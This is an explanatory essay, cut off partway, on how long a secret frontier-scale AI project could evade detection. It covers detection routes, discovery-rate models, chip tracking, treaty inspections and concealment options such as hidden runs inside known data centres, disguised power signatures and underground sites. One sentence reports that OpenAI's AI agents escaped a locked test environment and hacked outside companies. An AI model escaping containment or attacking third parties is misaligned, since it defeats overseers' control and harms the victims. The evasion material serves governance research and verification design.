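# How long could a large secret AI project stay hidden?

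## What counts as hidden, from whom, and for how long

AI governance researchers have not settled whether a state or a company could build a leading AI system in secret, or how long the secret would last. Training such a system takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and as much electricity as a city uses. In 2026 most developers assemble these openly, obtaining planning permits and issuing press releases. A government that wanted to avoid a rival's attention, or to break an agreement limiting AI development, would have to assemble them covertly.

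Some analysts expect rivals to find any large project soon after it begins. Others think a determined state could keep one hidden for years. Still others care less about how many years a project stays hidden than about how large it can grow before anyone notices. They disagree partly about the evidence, but also because they mean different things by "hidden" and "how long".

A *covert project* is an AI development effort whose owner hides its existence, not just its contents, from outsiders. A project is *frontier-scale* if it uses computing power comparable to what the leading AI developers use at the time.

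### What a frontier AI project consists of

*Compute* is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, that would do the same work. The research institute Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, divides the number of 8-bit operations per second in a chip's specification by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. A chip with twice the H100's rating counts as two H100e. The newsletter ChinaTalk uses the same method in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* but cautions against relying on operations per second alone. Two clusters with equal ratings can train a model at different speeds if one has less memory or slower links between its chips.

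Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres. The table lists the five with the most compute and, for comparison, a Chinese site whose size and cost Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | Owner | Compute (H100e) | Power for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
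| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

A thousand megawatts would power a city the size of San Diego. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to the figures in the table. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2. All these numbers are estimates. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That ranking, from early November, still had Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW.

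The leading developers each use more than one site. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, drawing on 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million. OpenAI rents nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies. Roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to serving its users, who number around a billion. A covert project would have no public customers, so it could match OpenAI's 2025 research effort with a little under 900,000 H100e.

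Projects at either end of the range cost billions of dollars. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Horinger, with a small fraction of the compute, cost an estimated $6.4 billion to build. Staff figures are harder to find. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding. This indicates the order of magnitude for one large developer, though a project without products to sell would need fewer people.

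The size that counts as frontier-scale also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the leading data centres of mid-2024 had only 100,000 H100e. The record for a single site has since doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100e around the start of 2028. A secret copy of Colossus 2 that never grew would by then have about 40 per cent of the compute of the largest known site, so it could stay hidden but no longer be large enough to cause the original concern.

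### Hidden buildings and hidden work

Hiding a data centre is different from hiding what a known data centre does. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these separately in their plan for checking that nobody makes undeclared use of large-scale compute. Inspectors would have to account for the use of every known AI data centre, and also establish that no party has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips that it could use for violations. In the plan, "large-scale" means thousands of AI chips running for several months, which is far below the frontier.

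A developer who hides work inside a known facility doesn't need a secret building or an unexplained power line. Large data centres run many jobs at once, and operators can divide a centre among users, so a secret training run could occupy a few halls of a site that also serves ordinary customers. Satellite pictures would not reveal the run, so outsiders would have to learn of it from the people involved, or from instruments and records that show what the chips were doing.

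The effort in those halls is still a covert project because outsiders do not know it exists. By contrast, when a defence ministry announces an AI laboratory and then classifies everything inside it, rivals know where to point their satellites and whom to try to recruit, even if they have no idea what the laboratory has achieved.

Spreading chips across several sites is a less proven option. Epoch AI notes that developers can link several campuses into one training cluster, but that this is uncommon and nobody has demonstrated it at frontier scale.

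A site can also be missing from public maps without being secret. In September 2026, the map in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary, uncatalogued facilities that nobody has tried to hide. The gap still matters because an analyst who cannot account for half of the world's chips cannot easily notice that a few per cent have been diverted to a secret site.

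### Hidden from whom

Rival intelligence services have the strongest tools for finding a secret project, including satellites, intercepted communications and recruited agents, but they also have reasons to keep quiet about what they find. Outsiders are unsure how much these services know about AI. ChinaTalk, for example, could only express hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's compute.

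Treaty inspectors for AI do not yet exist. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes how they could work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware by hand. The closest equivalent today is the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has voluntarily begun to embed in its offices. Such inspectors would be well placed to notice secret work in a facility they visit, but would struggle to find a building that nobody has told them about.

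Journalists and open-source analysts work from public material. Epoch AI's analysts, for example, explain in their ranking of data centres that they find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then measure each site using satellite images, permits and sometimes thermal images. Because most of the leads come from some kind of disclosure, this method works well for companies that announce their plans but gives weaker evidence about a state that announces nothing.

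Observers also include a country's own legislature, which approves the money for a state project. The government may hide the purpose of that money from most legislators, so a foreign intelligence service could know about a project that they unknowingly funded.

All these observers depend on four *detection routes*. Leaks come from people inside the project who talk to a newspaper, an inspector or a friend. Espionage is what a foreign intelligence service learns from agents, intercepted messages and hacked computers. Purchases leave traces with chip makers, shippers and banks, any of whom may notice an order that doesn't match any known data centre. Physical signs are the buildings, cooling equipment and power use that a satellite or a grid engineer can detect.

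### Starting and stopping the clock

*Time to detection* is the time from the start of a project to one of three stages of discovery: *suspicion*, when a rival has an indication that something is going on; *confident assessment*, when the rival is convinced; and *public exposure*, when somebody reveals the project publicly.

The starting point also needs to be specified, since it could be the decision to go ahead, the beginning of construction or the first training run. In an invented example, a government decides on a project, breaks ground a year later and starts the first training run eighteen months after that. A rival intelligence service gets its first indication of the project two years after the decision and is convinced after three and a half years. A newspaper prints the story six years after the decision.

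| Clock starts at | Time to suspicion | Time to confident assessment | Time to public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 2 years | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| Construction | 1 year | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| First training run | Suspected 6 months earlier | 1 year | 3.5 years |

This project stayed secret for six years, but a rival suspected it before any training had begun. Quoting only one of these facts would badly mislead a reader.

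How long a project has stayed hidden can depend heavily on which date counts as its start. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. Its dated site records show that Colossus 2 had no working compute at the end of February 2025 and about 280,000 H100e by 19 October, less than eight months later. A project inside an existing data centre has no construction date. The first training run is also an imprecise marker, because developers experiment a great deal before they commit to a final run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments of this sort.

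The right end point depends on who is asking. Suspicion is enough to justify a closer look or a request for an inspection. A government considering sanctions or withdrawal from an agreement will usually want a confident assessment first. Public exposure is the easiest stage to date afterwards, but a rival's intelligence service may have known for years and stayed silent to protect its source. An employee who goes to the press may also expose a project in a day, before any foreign service suspects it.

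### The discovery rate

The *discovery rate*, written r, is the chance per year that someone finds a project that is still hidden. Statisticians call it the hazard rate. If r stays constant, the chance that a project is still hidden after t years is

exp(−rt)

where exp is the exponential function. The reasoning is the same as for radioactive decay. In any short stretch of time, observers find a fixed share of the projects that are still hidden, so the hidden group shrinks in proportion to its own size.

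| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Still hidden after 1 year | 82% | 50% |
| After 2 years | 67% | 25% |
| After 5 years | 37% | 3% |
| After 10 years | 14% | 0.1% |
| Average time to discovery | 5 years | 1.4 years |

At a rate of 0.7, observers find half of projects in the first year, not 70 per cent, because the rate applies at each moment only to the projects that remain hidden. For the same reason, a rate can exceed 1, and with r = 2 the average project would stay hidden for six months. Each stage of discovery has its own rate, and the rate for suspicion will normally be the highest. Both values in the table are illustrations, for comparison with rates drawn from the history of secret programmes.

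If the detection routes work independently, their rates add up. Four routes with a rate of 0.05 each give a total of 0.2, even if none of them would alarm the project's managers on its own. But the routes probably aren't fully independent, because one can make another more effective. For example, a rumour from an employee may lead an analyst to order satellite pictures of a particular valley.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. The risk of discovery probably rises when construction starts and hiring picks up, and it may fall once the building has a roof and the staff have settled in. Projects also differ in how well they hide. If half of all covert projects are careful, with r = 0.2, and half are careless, with r = 0.7, then after five years about 20 per cent of the total remain hidden, and 92 per cent of those are careful ones. If a project has stayed hidden for five years,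 that is therefore a reason to think it is good at hiding, not that it is "due" for discovery.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading technology firms published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Reuters reported that they asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let countries deliberately slow automated AI development. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios'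 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Any agreement to pace AI development raises the problem of cheating. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". His November sequel outlined legislation that included limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. The strength of that objection depends on how likely it is that such a state could continue development undetected.

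Even developers find many properties of their own AI models difficult to verify directly, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Verification proposals therefore focus heavily on chips and data centres, which outsiders can at least try to count. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

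How much secrecy a violator needs depends on the rule. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build the next, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company that broke a 90-day rule would be working inside a known facility and would have to avoid discovery for only 90 days. At a discovery rate of 0.7 a year, it would succeed 84 per cent of the time. At the same rate, a state that broke a ten-year ban would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying hidden for the full ten years. To have an even chance of catching the company within the 90 days, observers would need a discovery rate of about 2.8 a year, four times the higher value in the table.

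## The case that a large project could not stay hidden for long

Governments could enforce a 90-day wait or a ten-year ban far more easily if nobody could keep a large project secret for more than a few months. Some researchers think this is already nearly true. Their main argument is that a frontier-scale project needs scarce chips, a great deal of electricity, big buildings and people with rare skills, and its owner has to hide the traces of all of these at once for as long as the project runs.

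### Evading every route at once

Chips are the hardest of these to get without dealing with well-known companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain with very few firms at each step. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

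Electricity use is also hard to disguise at this scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a secret one would have few others to hide among. However, cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw comparable amounts of power around the clock.

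Cooling equipment makes a data centre look unusual from above. A facility with 10,000 H100e takes up only about 2,000 square metres but must shed about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

A large project also involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers on three well-known AI models, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built, guarded and maintained the data centres, and the staff of the companies that supplied them. Any of these people, or an accountant who handled the invoices, might know enough to expose a secret site.

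Hiding a project from one method of detection may expose it to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have built underwater data centres, so the state would probably have to hire one of them, and its employees could reveal the project. Building underground avoids that problem but costs more and requires more workers than building above ground.

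This argument is strong because a project must get past every detection route to stay hidden. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of the four routes over some period. If the routes are independent, its chance of getting past all four is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance overall, it would need about a 95 per cent chance on each route.

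### What an agreement would add

Outsiders can watch for a secret project, and an international agreement could also give them the right to inspect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, wants governments to halt work on *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for this purpose. It proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would cap the size of training runs and keep large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities.

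Aaron Scher, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, argued in November 2025 that the agreement would make a large covert project hard to carry out in any country that had joined. Scher was responding to the objection that a country would sign and then cheat, and expected some cheating to go undetected.

Under the draft, intelligence services and police forces in the member countries would work together to find existing chips, using supply records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and *challenge inspections*, which are short-notice inspections of undeclared sites. New chips should be easier to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors could install cameras in those factories, count components at successive stages of production and check that the finished chips reach a declared data centre. With this *chip accounting*, a missing batch would show up as a gap in the count.

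A covert team might try to use the monitored chips instead. Developers would therefore have to hand over the code for any medium-sized training run, and inspectors would compare it with a list of approved techniques. The team could still invent new methods, but it would need hidden chips to try them at scale.

Scher would also keep track of researchers. Scher roughly guesses that if the 500 most important ones stopped frontier work, progress in algorithms would drop to about a third of its current speed. Two great powers could probably monitor 500 known people, and they could also place auditors inside AI companies, much as the US government keeps two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

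The plan for research is less convincing than the plan for chips. Scher cites early findings that developers made about two-thirds of recent algorithmic advances with less computing power than 16 H100s, and counting chips would not stop a small team from doing such work. The list of 500 also depends on people doing the research. Scher thought in late 2025 that AI systems were not yet driving progress, and warned that verification would get harder if they did. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading developers.

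If leaders believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, Scher expects them to spend billions of dollars on better verification should the first methods fall short, and to threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure they cannot inspect. A government tempted to cheat would have to consider both its chance of getting caught and the consequences.

Scher is optimistic about verification, but guesses that inspectors would still miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e, a stock that would shrink as chips wore out. A covert project with 10,000 H100e would have less than 1 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2. The upper estimate leaves room for quite a large secret project. If one owner had managed to collect all 500,000, the project would have about a third of the compute of Colossus 2, and five times as much as the leading data centres of mid-2024.

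A commenter on "AI 2040: Plan A", a proposal for managing advanced AI by treaty, informally estimated the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 per cent. The commenter gave no data or model, and assumed that the leading powers had already blown up their own chip-making machines to prove that they were serious. The estimate is also hard to use because it has no time limit. If 70 per cent is the chance of discovery within one year, the discovery rate is about 1.2 per year. If it is the chance within ten years, the rate is 0.12 per year and the average project would stay hidden for more than eight years.

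### What rivals can see without an agreement

Other writers think large projects are already visible enough to detect without inspectors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this visibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. In their theory, if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, for example by hacking or recruiting insiders, and as a last resort by attacking its data centres.

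A state cannot sabotage a project that it doesn't know about, so the theory only works if rivals can see each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly take for granted that they can, and write of the "relative ease of (cyber) espionage and sabotage". They discuss a proposed American project to build superintelligence at a compound in the desert, which satellites would easily spot. They add that a state could spy on most AI companies with just one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging program that many offices use.

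They also consider a state that buries its data centre, though mainly as protection from missiles. Construction would take three to five times as long as usual, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the site would be difficult, expanding it later would be even harder, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still get in.

Their theory also requires early discovery, because rivals have to be convinced and act before the project is nearly complete. Suppose a project needs two years from breaking ground to reach a dangerous capability. For rivals to have a 90 per cent chance of a confident assessment within those two years, the discovery rate for that stage would have to be about 1.15 a year, or higher if they need time to prepare the sabotage. The paper offers no evidence that the actual rate is that high.

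The desert compound would be American, and a Chinese state programme seems less likely than a Californian company to use Slack and iPhones. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a critique of the theory of deterrence by sabotage, argues that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, and that chips and buildings are poor guides to a project's progress. DeepSeek was not a secret company, yet senior American officials said that the quality of its R1 model surprised them when it was released in January 2025. To deter by sabotage, an intelligence service must therefore judge how close a covert project is to success as well as find it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this criticism, since they want states to demand inspections and other transparency measures rather than rely on espionage alone.

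In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also think a superintelligence project would be visible, and they use this to argue against racing to build one. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they reason, rivals would have grounds to attack the project before it was finished. The racing state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how far the project had got, or believed they could win the race themselves. But if rivals did not understand superintelligence, there would be no reason to race, and they would believe they could win only if the race were dangerously close.

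Katzke and Futerman call keeping a large AI project secret "likely impossible given the scale required" in their paper's summary, but only unlikely in the body. They say a rival could monitor energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and the activity of researchers, and note that even the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, leaked to the Soviet Union. The construction of huge data centres would also be visible to *national technical means*, the satellites and other remote monitoring that a state can use without anyone's permission. They conclude that if a state could not hide such a project from its rivals, the rivals could check that it was keeping a promise not to start one.

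Katzke and Futerman spend only a few sentences on each of these signs and do not estimate how soon a rival would notice any of them. They make a good case that a project on this scale would leave evidence, but it is less clear that a rival would put it together in time.

### The premises that carry the weight

All of these arguments are much weaker if the detection routes are not independent. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification for an AI agreement. Three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Of the last three, only intelligence work is likely to be effective if the inspected state refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that all three are weaker if the project's staff are few, loyal and closely watched. If the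 same discipline that keeps employees quiet also keeps purchases and buildings inconspicuous, a project with an 80 per cent chance of evading each of four routes could have a chance of evading them all that is much closer to 80 per cent than to the 41 per cent expected if the routes were independent.

Detection also depends on somebody looking. Some critics of deterrence by sabotage doubted that states would grasp the importance of AI soon enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that intelligence services "do not need much excuse to spy" on a rival's AI development, because spying on rivals' technology is their job even when little is at stake. This seems a fair assumption for the US and China, but it is harder to rely on for a third country, or for a company secretly breaking a rule inside a known data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja concede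 that where visibility is poor, states may act too early or on a mistaken reading of what a rival is doing.

Finally, the case holds only if the project is large. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates show that the physical signs fade quickly as a facility gets smaller.

| Compute (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual on such a small building |
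| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

They conclude that outsiders can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100e, but they base this figure on a single piece of open research and assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If the owner is trying to hide it, they think concealing 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but that nobody can rule it out. Their rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster is on the order of a million chips, because they expect about that many to remain without a known owner after further tracing.

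A secret copy of Colossus 2 would be almost 150 times the size at which they expect detection to become hard. But a covert project needs to be that large only if it must keep up with the frontier. A project aiming for a fixed level of capability will be able to use a smaller building each year as algorithms improve and chips get faster. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that cheaper training, or training spread over many sites, could make control harder.

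## The case that it could stay hidden for years

A covert project can last even if outsiders see the building, as long as its owner misleads them about what happens inside. Governments have hidden large programmes before. The Soviet Union, for example, violated the treaty that bans biological weapons (Perry World House, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). An AI project might have better cover than a weapons plant, because a secret data centre could look much like the many legitimate ones.

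### Ordinary data centres as cover

The number of large data centres worldwide is very uncertain, so the estimate of about 500 is weak evidence that a secret one would stand out. Pilz and Heim are 70 per cent confident that between 335 and 1,325 data centres exceed 10 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this range is probably too low, because it leaves out Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. The range also dates from 2023, before much of the current construction boom. A secret data centre could also be mistaken for a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 of these in the United States alone, with individual sites of up to 500 megawatts.

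Most data centres also have little to do with AI. Other computing used more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity, according to a 2024 figure in Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An analyst who spots a new data centre therefore needs more evidence before suspecting a secret AI project.

In a hypothetical example, an intelligence service examines 1,000 large data centres, one of which houses a covert project. Its method has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the covert site, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. This produces about 50 false alarms, so each flagged site has less than a 2 per cent chance of being the covert one. The service would have to recruit agents, order better pictures or request inspections for every flagged site.

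Analysts also know more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. Epoch AI had traced most of the leading chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten found that the sites it had mapped held only 15 per cent of them. Epoch AI has since mapped more sites.

Hiding among similar sites works best for medium-sized projects. Hundreds of other sites look like a 10- or 20-megawatt one, but only a handful would look like a second Colossus 2, at more than 1,200 megawatts.

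### Visible sites with hidden work

A military base offers another kind of cover, since nobody expects an army to explain its fences, guards or new construction. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspections could also be politically difficult, because a rule covering every medium-sized data centre could include those that run a government's classified networks.

Commercial data centres can have military customers too. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates security threats, found that a regional subsidiary of the state-owned company China Telecom runs at least four data centres in Xinjiang and serves bodies designated as military or intelligence agencies. C4ADS was studying surveillance technology, not secret AI training, but its finding makes commercial ownership weaker evidence of commercial use. A country may also operate a data centre in another country, so the location of the chips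 does not prove who controls them.

Outside signals are unlikely to reveal secret work inside a declared data centre. Perry World House therefore suggests that owners account for enough of their chip use that the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", is acceptably small. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors check the design of each data centre for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

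A declared facility may be much worse cover than it seems, because its power use can reveal that it is training a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of training, and it caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise escaped detection for a day about one time in seven, and it required 93 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. Hiding a project this way would be expensive and would not work for long if inspectors could read the meters continuously, but a state that refused them access would keep its cover.

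### Secrecy in a closed society

Governments with tight control over their citizens can also limit leaks. For example, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, China, had built a working prototype of a machine that prints the finest circuits on chips, though it had not yet produced usable chips. Former engineers from ASML, the only company that sells such machines, worked there under false names. The electronics company Huawei, which helps coordinate thousands of engineers across the wider effort, kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work.

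The prototype was complete in early 2025. That April, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The public didn't learn of the machine until December, so the laboratory stayed out of the news for most of a year after finishing the prototype. It had probably stayed out of the news for several years before that too, given that China began its drive to recruit foreign-trained chip experts in 2019.

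The case is good evidence that a closed state can keep specialists quiet for a long time, though two people with knowledge of the project eventually talked to Reuters. It is weaker evidence that a data centre could stay hidden, because the prototype, which fills nearly a whole factory floor, is still tiny compared with a frontier-scale site. Foreign intelligence services may also have known about the prototype long before journalists did.

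### Why some researchers would rather track chips

Doubts about finding hidden sites have already influenced plans for verification. Scher is fairly optimistic that a treaty could work, but does not base that optimism on searching for buildings. In an appendix to their paper, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should focus on tracking AI chips from the factory.

Their main reason is that inspectors may have to worry about quite small sites, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many of them. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it could get the chips. Such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and they think that is too little to reveal it. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year. If that continues, the same computing will need only about a tenth of the power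 after five years.

They add that an agreement on AI mainly concerns chips. Inspectors who visited every sizeable data centre would spend most of their time in buildings without AI hardware, and would still have to count the chips in the rest. Tracking chips from production is also more practical because fewer than 20 factories make them.

Scher and Thiergart would still search for secret sites and would also monitor data centre construction. They think a focus on data centres may be enough where nobody is trying very hard to cheat, as with domestic regulation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible ways to check for covert projects. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that splitting up a project carries its own risks, since the discovery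 of one site could expose the others.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They expect that as dangerous AI comes to need less compute, the search for hidden sites, which gets harder as clusters shrink, will fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of declared sites. If chip tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, to find existing chips. A state planning to cheat would therefore have good reason to set chips aside before it signed.

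Chip tracking also requires access to the factories, which may get harder to obtain if China makes a larger share of the world's AI chips with its own equipment. The Chinese government wants the Shenzhen prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Once China could supply itself, outsiders could count its new chips only if it let inspectors into its factories or if spies got the figures another way.

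### The Beijing military complex

A construction site near Beijing has become an example of how a military project might hide an AI project. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese army was building a complex about 30 kilometres south-west of the capital (*China builds huge wartime military command centre in Beijing*). Satellite images showed deep holes on a site of about 600 hectares. US intelligence believed the complex would serve as a wartime command centre, and officials said it would be at least ten times the size of the Pentagon.

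Construction began in mid-2024, according to El Cronista's *China está construyendo un complejo militar*, a Spanish version of the Financial Times report. Military experts expected the site to contain large bunkers for China's military leaders. Renny Babiarz, who used to analyze satellite images for the US government, saw signs of several possible underground facilities connected by passages, according to Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025). Some experts questioned whether the area was suitable for bunkers. The Financial Times did not mention AI.

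The link to AI is an inference by one essayist, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Webster suggested in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could conceal a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level intelligence. The site has plenty of room and a lake nearby, and its military purpose would explain the heavy security. But Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, and nobody had published any by early December 2026.

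Webster (2025) was more cautious in a longer article, *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, writing only that China "may be considering" an AGI data centre at the complex. Webster also found little public evidence that the Chinese state regarded an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat.

Webster's inference is weak because one would expect a wartime command centre to be large and guarded and to have tunnels whether or not it also housed an AI project. Evidence of chip deliveries, or of far more electricity use than a headquarters needs, would be much more informative. Webster adds, correctly, that a Chinese government committed to a covert project would hide the evidence, but this means that finding nothing at the site would hardly count against the theory.

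If China was trying to hide the complex, it did not succeed for long. The newspaper published its report about seven months after construction began, and American intelligence was already watching the site closely. But if there were an AI project inside, outsiders might still need years to confirm it.

### Suspicion without proof

People who think a project could stay hidden for years rely partly on this gap between suspicion and proof. Even very good evidence may not persuade everyone. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples, yet some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw further intelligence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts this and argues that superintelligence is unlikely to leave such a clear physical trace.

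Governments also have reason to fear a false alarm. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the US sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. Acting on that mistake could start a conflict. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* raises a related problem for deterrence by sabotage: states have not agreed on clear limits for AI development, and could not reliably tell whether a rival had crossed them.

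A simple calculation illustrates how much the gap could matter. Suppose that a rival comes to suspect hidden projects at a rate of 0.7 a year and that, once it suspects one, it becomes convinced at a rate of 0.2 a year. The average time to a confident assessment is the sum of the average times for the two steps, 1.4 years and 5 years, or 6.4 years in all. If a is the first rate and b the second, the chance that the rival is still not convinced after t years is

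(a × exp(−bt) − b × exp(−at)) / (a − b)

| Time since start | Rival suspects or is convinced | Rival is convinced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 5% |
| 2 years | 75% | 16% |
| 5 years | 97% | 50% |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 81% |

Both rates are illustrative, but an agreement could change the second more than the first. If a right to demand challenge inspections raised it from 0.2 to 2, the average time to a confident assessment would fall from 6.4 years to less than two. A project's chance of staying hidden for years therefore depends heavily on whether its owner can turn inspectors away and whether rivals are willing to treat a refusal as proof.

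### Limited attention and modest projects

Intelligence services also have limited staff and many places to watch. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, several of them with more than one site, and expects this kind of dispersion to stretch both US and Chinese services. Limited attention protects an ordinary-looking data centre much better than a famous one, and it no longer protects the complex near Beijing.

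The remaining premise is that a modest project may be enough. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a project that needs all 1,475,000 H100e of Colossus 2 today would need about 55,000 in three years. That is below the 100,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal.

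The covert team would still have to obtain those better algorithms. It could copy much of what it needs as long as developers elsewhere publish their methods or fail to protect them. If an agreement also stopped most frontier research, the team would have to make more of the improvements itself, using some of its hidden chips for experiments. The amount of compute it needs would then probably fall more slowly.

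## The case that size matters more than time

A secret project that achieves little is not much of a threat, even if it stays hidden for ten years. Some researchers therefore ask how far a covert project would get before anyone found it. The simplest measure of this is compute multiplied by time. A project with 10,000 H100e that stayed hidden for ten years would do 100,000 H100e-years of work, which Colossus 2 does in 25 days.

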